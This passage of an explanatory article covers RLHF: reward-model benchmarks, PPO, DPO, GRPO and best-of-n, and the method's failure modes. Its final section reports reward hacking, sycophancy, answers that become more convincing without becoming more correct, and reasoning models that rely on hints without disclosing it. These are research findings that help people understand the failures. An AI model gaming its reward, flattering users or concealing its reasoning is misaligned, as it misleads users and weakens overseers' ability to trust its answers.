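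In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the written reasoning improves accuracy. Their 14-billion-parameter model gives an immediate verdict, writes a short reflection and then gives a final verdict. Reflection improved accuracy by 2 points on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, and by 9 points on RM-Bench, a harder one. Part of this gain may come from the training, which rewarded only the final verdict. The model's confidence in its first verdict predicted well whether that verdict was right, so it could skip the reflection when it was confident and keep most of the gain. This saves computation compared with one rival model, which writes about 900 to 1,100 tokens for each judgement.

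Generative reward models are much more sensitive to the order of the answers than models that give each answer a single score. In a test reported in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), swapping the order changed a generative model's verdict 21.9% of the time, but changed the result of a model that scores each answer separately only 0.19% of the time. Reinforcement learning also needs a score, while a generative model gives a verdict. *RRC* (2026) describes a method that builds the reward from the model's ranking of several answers, because these models are better at ranking than at producing numbers.

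### Scores on current benchmarks

Most benchmarks for reward models give the model requests with one better answer and one or more worse ones, and measure the percentage of cases where it picks the better answer. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RM-Bench, which tests whether a model scores substance above style, for instance by comparing a good answer that has a subtle error with a weaker but more polished one. JudgeBench uses difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. PPE Preference compares models' choices with those of real people.

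RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to the first benchmark. It offers four answers instead of two, so guessing scores 25%, and about 70% of its requests are previously unreleased requests that people had typed to chatbots. One part asks questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the model doesn't strongly favour red over green. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the best result at its release in 2025 was 77.2%.

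The table gives results from Zhu and colleagues and from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). All figures are percentages, and a dash means neither paper gives a result.

| Model (parameters) | Output | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental version (8 billion) | Score | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 79.8 |
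| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) | Score | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| INF-ORM (70 billion) | Score | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| J1 (70 billion) | Reasoning and verdict | 93.3 | – | 82.7 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| CAMEL with reflection (14 billion) | Reasoning and verdict | 92.8 | – | 84.2 | 71.6 | – |
| CAMEL without reflection (14 billion) | Verdict | 90.5 | – | 74.8 | 65.2 | – |

Ordinary Bradley-Terry models have the highest scores in the table. Skywork-Reward-V2 beats CAMEL on all three benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues used, but their comparison omits it and they present CAMEL as the state of the art. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks reasoning models with 32 billion parameters first on the same three benchmarks, in a comparison with models that judge by written criteria or use tools.

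Skywork's advantage seems to come from its data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from public collections and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models. In an earlier trial, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons brought no improvement, but a model trained on about 290,000 carefully checked ones beat the best previous open model. The experimental version also trained on rejected comparisons with the winner and loser swapped, and improved further.

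Reasoning still helps when the judge has to work out what is correct. OpenAI's o3-mini, a general reasoning model from 2025, scored 86.2% on JudgeBench at its highest setting, ahead of both Skywork models. It scored higher than they did on reasoning and code but lower on knowledge.

Reward models are much less accurate at predicting people's choices. The experimental Skywork model scores 97.8% on RewardBench but 79.8% on PPE Preference, where most of the other models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested score between 60% and 70%. Few benchmarks test whether a reward model can tell one person's preferences from another's. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that does, Personalized RewardBench, which compares answers of similar overall quality and tests whether the model follows a particular user's criteria.

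A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently improve results even on other benchmarks. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a study of 49 practical uses in which a reward model's accuracy on pairs was only weakly related to the quality of the resulting system. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted performance well when the reward model only had to pick the best of several finished answers. For reinforcement learning, the reward model also had to come from the same model family as the policy, or results could be much worse.

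Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained some models to reason before judging short stories and others to give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested. But when the judges' verdicts were used to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced better story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons.

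A larger model trained on Reddit votes, rather than a panel of readers, measured quality in this experiment. That model gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured judges of the same type. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

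## How is the language model trained on that score?

The last stage of RLHF trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In this stage, InstructGPT's policy wrote 256,000 answers to 31,000 unlabelled requests, all from customers, or about eight answers per request.

### One training step

A step begins with a request x, drawn at random. The policy writes an answer y, and the reward model returns a score, r(x, y). The algorithm then subtracts the KL penalty:

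adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to request x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of this stage. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose a 200-token answer scores 1.5, and each token's probability is 10% higher under the policy than under the reference model. The sum is 200 × log 1.1, or 19.1. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.38 and the adjusted reward is 1.12.

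If the policy is less likely than the reference model to write the answer, the logarithm is negative and the answer gets a small bonus. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is never negative. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer to each request.

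The algorithm then has to raise or lower the probability of the answer. In supervised learning, calculus gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the loss. That doesn't work directly here, because a small change in the parameters either leaves the chosen tokens as they were or switches one of them, so the score jumps instead of changing smoothly. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, gets around this by working with the answer's probability, which does change smoothly:

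gradient of the average reward = average of [ reward × gradient of log π(y|x) ]

The average on the right is over answers the policy generates, so a batch of sampled answers is enough to estimate it. For each sampled answer, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction that makes that answer more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward.

If every reward were positive, this rule would raise the probability of every answer the policy wrote, including poor ones. Better answers would still become more likely than poor ones in the end, because their increases would be larger, but the updates would be noisy. Most algorithms therefore subtract the expected reward from the actual reward and use the difference, called the advantage. In the Moon-landing example, the lecture on gravity earned 0, the child's version earned 1, and the expected reward was 0.1 at first. The lecture has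 an advantage of −0.1 and the child's version has one of 0.9, so the algorithm lowers the probability of the lecture a little each time it appears and raises the probability of the child's version a lot.

### The value estimate and the clipped update

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO adds a value model and limits the size of each update.

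The value model predicts the reward the finished answer will receive, based on the request and the part of the answer written so far. This lets the algorithm give different tokens different amounts of credit. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when the policy writes "rocket", that token's advantage starts at 0.3. Because a word's effect may become clear only later in the answer, PPO then adds the changes at later tokens, usually with steadily decreasing weights. The algorithm trains the value model alongside the policy, using the answers' actual rewards. Ouyang and colleagues started their value model as a copy of the 6-billion-parameter reward model and used a value model of that size with every policy.

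The limit on updates is there because generating answers is slow, so it pays to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch, and the advantages become less reliable. PPO therefore keeps track of ρ, the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. For each token with advantage A, it maximises:

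min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. InstructGPT was trained with an ε of 0.2, so for a token that starts with a probability of 0.10, the limits are 0.08 and 0.12. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat after that, which removes the incentive to raise it further. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.08 and is flat below that. The minimum in the formula keeps the clip from applying when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. For example, if a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.05, the objective still pushes its probability back up at full strength.

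Clipping limits how much the policy changes within a batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the reference model over the whole run. Without the penalty, the policy could still move a long way through many small steps that clipping allows. InstructGPT's run had about 500 batches of 512 answers. The team split each batch into eight parts and made one update from each, for a total of about 4,000 updates.

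Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a policy acting at random scored 0 and the best run scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with an ε of 0.2. Versions that replaced the clip with a KL penalty on each update scored between 0.62 and 0.74, and a version with neither scored −0.39, mainly because it did very badly on one task. The networks were tiny, and the results may not apply to language models. Zeng and colleagues report an argument that fine-tuning a language model doesn't produce the noisy estimates that justify limiting updates as PPO does, so plain REINFORCE would be enough.

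### InstructGPT's full objective

The first models that Ouyang and colleagues trained with PPO did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers call this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of [ log π(z) ]

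The first average is over requests x and the policy's answers y, and π_SFT is the fine-tuned model used as the reference. The second is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. The team set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every answer, about two million in all. The extra term greatly reduced the drop in scores on the standard tests, and raters liked the answers about as much as before. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with this term.

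PPO needs a lot of memory because it uses four models. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and reference models had 175 billion parameters each, and the reward and value models had 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion.

### The policy that training aims for

Leaving out the pretraining term, we can work out exactly which policy would maximise the objective. For a single request, the objective is:

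J = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The sum is over all possible answers. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) )

The terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't sum to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the previous line gives J = β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π and π* are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β).

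Suppose the reference model has three possible answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. When β is 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing each result by their total, 2.38, gives the new probabilities. The table shows the results for three values of β.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average reward |
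|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Best policy, β = 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 |

The order of the answers can change quite suddenly as β falls. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show that a rare answer overtakes a common one when its reward is higher by more than β times the logarithm of the ratio of their old probabilities. Answer A was 14 times as probable as answer C, and log 14 is 2.64, so C, whose reward is 3 points higher, overtakes A at any β below about 1.14.

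InstructGPT's β was 0.02, far lower than any in the table. At that value, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, so the best policy would almost always give the highest-scoring answer. A run of 4,000 updates presumably ends well before the model reaches that policy, so both the penalty and the length of training limit the model.

An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies that probability. Li and Liu point out that a language model gives most token sequences some probability, so exact zeros are unusual. In practice, an answer must be probable enough to turn up during training, because the reward model only scores answers the policy writes. This limit matters for the dispute over whether RLHF can give a model new abilities.

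### Training on the preferences directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the formula above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores for the same request, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels. In the example, at a β of 1, answer C's probability rose from 0.05 to 0.42 and answer A's fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is about 2.13 for C and −0.87 for A, and the difference is 3, exactly the gap between their rewards.

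A policy and a reference model therefore define a reward between them. Rafailov and colleagues put that reward into the ordinary reward-model loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

Training begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the predicted chance that a rater chooses the preferred answer is 50%. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the difference is log 4 and the prediction rises to 80% at a β of 1. As with a reward model, training gives the most weight to the comparisons that the policy predicts worst. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

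DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy generates no text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as more stable than RLHF and much simpler to implement. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising, answering single requests and controlling the sentiment of a text.

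However, the DPO loss includes only the answers in the data. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. Raters have compared only the first two and preferred the first. The loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, even if much of the freed probability has gone to the third answer. Under the reweighting formula, the third answer's probability would have stayed at zero. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy has the form given by that formula, but training does not enforce this.

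A real model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but it can similarly shift probability towards answers that the comparisons don't cover. Developers can reduce this problem by running DPO "online", collecting new comparisons of the model's current answers. Zeng and colleagues cite a comparison on the HH-RLHF dataset in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with 28% ties. They conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most out of a language model, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a modest lead on one dataset with one AI judge.

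### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. The policy writes n answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

In the table's example, the reference model writes answer C only 5% of the time. If it writes 16 answers, the chance that C appears at least once is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%, and the reward model will then select it. With 64 answers, the chance is 96%. This method requires writing all 16 or 64 answers for every request, for as long as the model is in use, whereas a trained policy needs to write only one.

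Best-of-n is still a useful standard of comparison, because a trained model should either beat it or match it with less computation. According to an early post in the newsletter Interconnects, reinforcement learning did poorly against best-of-n in WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web.

### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the reinforcement learning but drops PPO's value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same request, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest:

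advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers receive rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 4, the average and standard deviation are both 1.5, and the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO, unlike PPO, can't credit one word more than another. The rest of the update is much like PPO's, with the same clip and a KL penalty.

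A related method called RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For the same four rewards, it gives advantages of −2, −0.67, −0.67 and 3.33. Dividing by the standard deviation matters when scores are close. In GRPO, rewards of 0.99 and 1.01 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2, which are −1 and 1. With a learned reward model, a gap of 0.02 may be only noise.

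GRPO still needs rewards, which can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the answer, as in RLVR. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used GRPO with program-checked rewards to train its reasoning model R1. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

### Cost, stability and current use

The table compares the four methods when a reward model supplies the scores.

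| Method | Learns from | Models needed in training | Text written in training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Scores of new answers | Policy, reference, reward, value | One answer or more per request | Memory and complexity |
| GRPO | Scores compared within a group | Policy, reference, reward | Several answers per request | No signal when scores are equal |
| DPO | Stored comparisons | Policy, reference | None | Answers the comparisons don't cover |
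| Best-of-n | No training of the policy | None beyond the reward model | None | n answers for every request in use |

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes practical difficulties shared by all the methods that generate new answers. Answers vary greatly in length, so some machines sit idle while others finish generating. Developers can avoid the wait by continuing to train, but then the algorithm learns from answers written by an outdated version of the policy. A run can also continue for a long time without improving the model. Each update changes the answers that the policy writes next, so an error in the rewards affects the rest of training.

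According to the survey, the team that developed DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, found training unstable and rewards noisy in its first GRPO experiments. The team also saw "entropy collapse", in which a policy assigns nearly all the probability to one option for each next token. Its answers to the same request are then almost identical, so comparing them is of little use.

No single algorithm had replaced the others by late 2026. In October, Zeng and colleagues reported that researchers use both PPO and REINFORCE, and described GRPO as successful for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compare 14 software frameworks for this kind of training. They say that GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, incorporates advances in reinforcement learning, but they don't name the algorithm.

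Another method, on-policy distillation, has become an active area of research. The policy writes an answer, and a stronger or more specialised model supplies its probabilities for each token, which the policy learns to match. This gives feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists many recent variants. Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model cited in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), combines on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning in several subject areas.

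### Why practice helps when it adds no information

The success of the two-stage route is harder to explain than it seems. Everything the reward model contains about raters' preferences comes from the stored comparisons, and no person rates the new answers. The data processing inequality is a theorem that processing data can't increase the information it carries about its source. Training a reward model can therefore lose information about what raters want, but neither the model nor the sampled answers can add any. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so we might expect it to do better.

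The argument applies only while the reward model stays fixed. If people rate the new answers, or a program runs tests on them, each result does add information.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) first proved that training with or without a separate reward model produces the same policy in an idealised case, where policies and reward models can represent exactly the same set of scoring rules and training always finds the exact optimum. This holds for any number of comparisons.

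They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using the Pythia family of open language models. Both routes used the DPO loss, so a better algorithm couldn't explain any difference. On the direct route, the policy learned from the human comparisons. On the two-stage route, a reward model learned from the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy learned from the best and worst as a pair.

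GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the summaries from the two-stage route, although both policies had gone through the same number of updates. The advantage was about 10 to 12 percentage points whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only a small fraction. The reward model could even improve a policy that had already learned from those comparisons through DPO.

Swamy and colleagues checked several possible explanations:

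- **More training examples.** Extra sampled answers might make the best policy easier to find, even if they carry no new information. But adding requests until the training set was almost three times as large barely improved the results.
- **More varied data.** Reward models might gain more than policies do from comparisons of many kinds of text. But the two-stage route still improved on DPO when all the comparisons came from a single model's answers.
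- **Staying close to the reference model.** DPO may control drift less well. But both routes used the same form of penalty in this experiment, and the gap remained.
- **Better judgement of unfamiliar answers.** The separate reward model was indeed better at this than the reward implied by a DPO policy. But it was also better on familiar answers, which leaves open why two models with the same starting point and data should differ at all.

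Their explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. They illustrate this with a maze. To judge a route, a model only has to learn that good routes reach the exit without going through walls, and a few examples may be enough. To find a route from any starting point, it has to learn the right direction at every junction.

With limited data, a neural network tends to learn a simple rule before a complicated one. The reward model can therefore learn a fairly simple rule for judging summaries, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that writes well by that rule. This limits the search to policies that are best by some simple standard, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. The reward DPO learns is a sum over the tokens of the answer, so at each token the policy must already reflect how well every possible continuation would turn out. On this account, the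 added computation from sampling helps training use more of the information already in the comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with summaries of only two words, which leave little to plan. The two-stage route improved on DPO by about 1 percentage point at most. They then replaced the judge's preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE word-overlap formula. To judge well by this standard, a model would need the human-written summary used for comparison, which it could then copy out. The two-stage route brought no improvement here, although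 a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

The two-word test is more convincing than the ROUGE-L test. A reward model that can't see the human summary will probably predict ROUGE-L badly, and training on a bad reward model should fail under almost any explanation. But two-word texts may leave less room for any method to outperform the others. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. If it is right, reinforcement learning should have a larger advantage on tasks that need more planning, such as long conversations or work with software tools, but their experiments covered only summaries.

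## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please raters?

In one of OpenAI's early experiments, people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp a ball by comparing videos of its attempts. The flat images gave them little sense of depth, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to grasp it.

RLHF rewards what people approve of, and their approval is sometimes mistaken. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method's problems into those that arise in the human feedback, in the reward model and in the training of the policy. The robotic hand failed because of the feedback, since even a perfect reward model would have reproduced the raters' mistake. In other cases raters judge well, but the reward model learns the wrong pattern from their choices. Training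 the policy can make either fault worse, because it favours the answers that score highest, even when those scores are mistaken.

### Over-optimisation

If training pushes hard enough against an imperfect score, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarising models with KL penalties of different strengths, so that some moved much further from the starting model than others. Human raters found that light training improved the summaries. With heavier training their ratings fell, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries they liked less. One heavily trained model summarised a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. Its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended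 in "pls". The same model used "stubbornly postponees" in its summary of a post about a work computer.

Human ratings cost too much to map this curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by replacing the raters with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and treated its score as true quality. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these judgements. They then optimised a policy against each small model, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

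The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's own score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The number α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. As an example with invented coefficients, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. Picking the best of 16 answers then gives a gold score of 0.90. The score peaks at 1.00 with about 148 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. The shape of this curve is based on real results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β −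 1) and returns to the starting quality at about 2.72 times that distance.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the run early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The experiment leaves out the raters' own errors, because the gold model is right by definition.

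Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If a score is the sum of true quality and an equally large random error, both normally distributed, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from familiar text. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has criticised reward models on similar grounds.

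Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality.

Researchers disagree about whether the fall is inevitable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call it a "structural guarantee". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample: a reward model that scores every answer 5 points too high still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n can't make the answers worse. The damage comes from mistakes at the top of the ranking. According to the theoretical analysis in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model that correctly ranks only the best 10% of answers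 can train a nearly optimal policy, even if it misjudges the rest. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had come to give high scores to apologies, and the policy apologised so persistently that training collapsed.

The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and it decreased most when each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The gains shrank after three rounds for most versions of the method, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

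### Longer answers

Raters often prefer longer answers, sometimes rightly, because they contain more information. To find out how much of RLHF's benefit comes from length, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons. These came from human ratings of long answers to questions in the WebGPT project, votes on a technical forum, and machine-made preferences between conversational replies. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on the WebGPT questions, from 203 to 257 on the technical ones, and from 59 to 94 in conversation.

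The researchers then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the improvement in reward remained on the WebGPT questions, compared with 27% for conversation and 53% for the technical questions, where answers had been close to the length limit from the start.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length and ignored their content. On the WebGPT questions, language models acting as judges preferred these answers to the fine-tuned model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The results for the other two sets were just as close. The judges may favour length themselves, but that doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model, it was longer than the length-trained model's answers but won only 48% of the time. They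 suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

Raters are only partly to blame, because a reward model can exaggerate their preferences. The one Stiennon and colleagues trained favored longer summaries more than people did. The researchers had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

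Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to remove this preference. Stronger KL penalties, length penalties and discarding long answers mostly produced shorter answers than ordinary PPO, but at a lower reward, and some runs failed to improve at all. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length removed the correlation between length and score, but also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

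Some newer reward models have overcorrected for the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length, and a correct one almost three times as long. The oldest model favoured the long version. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was long.

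Their remedy changes the list of numbers from which a reward model computes its score. They averaged the lists for long answers and short answers separately, took the difference between the averages as the "length direction", and removed that component from every list before scoring. This narrowed the gap in both kinds of model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Another method, in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), had a much smaller effect. It reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.53 to 0.47, the best result among the methods compared.

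Correcting one flaw may also introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using scores from a Skywork reward model, minus a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The last two changes did not occur without the penalty. The researchers explain that when training can no longer raise the score through length, it uses other features that tend to go with high scores.

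They also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it. To find out, a developer has to examine what the policy writes after training. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with enough evidence to show which had happened.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Raters may prefer answers that confirm what they already think, and a reward model trained on their choices will then reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that reward models often score an answer that agrees with the user higher than a correct one.

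In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

Fein and colleagues measured the problem in their five reward models. They used only questions that the reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model favoured it. Ideally, it would favour 0% of incorrect suggestions and 100% of correct ones.

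| Reward model | Agrees with an incorrect suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen, 8 billion) | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8 billion) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen, 0.6 billion) | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute for AI (Llama, 8 billion) | 58% | Over 99% |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa, older) | 63% | 60% |

So even the best of these models abandoned a correct judgement about a quarter of the time because the user suggested something else. Removing a single direction had worked for length, but here it couldn't reduce agreement with incorrect suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. This is understandable, because a user's suggestion is often good evidence about the right answer.

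Casper and colleagues point out that models are already sycophantic after pretraining, and that it remains unclear how much RLHF adds. Wang and colleagues describe a test of twelve models in which sycophancy increased with capability, apparently because stronger models are better at working out what the user believes. Wang and colleagues think simple penalties can deal with stock phrases of agreement, but not with an answer that leaves out the evidence against the user's view.

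### Convincing mistakes

Raters can also prefer an answer because it sounds right. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with people who had limited time to check a model's answers. RLHF made the answers more convincing to these people but not more often correct.

More time would prevent only some of these misjudgements. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In another, people overlooked security flaws that AI assistants had introduced into code. Raters who miss errors like these will give higher ratings to answers that hide them better.

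Training can make a model's answers look more polished while making them less accurate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with GRPO to maximize an imperfect automatic score. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. These results don't show whether a lawyer would have believed the answers.

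When a program can check the answer, RLVR removes the need to persuade a rater. But the program usually checks only the final result. Wang and colleagues note that a lucky guess with an invented justification earns the same reward as sound reasoning. They also cite work finding that reinforcement learning made recent reasoning models rely more on hints in the question, without a matching increase in how often the models disclosed this.

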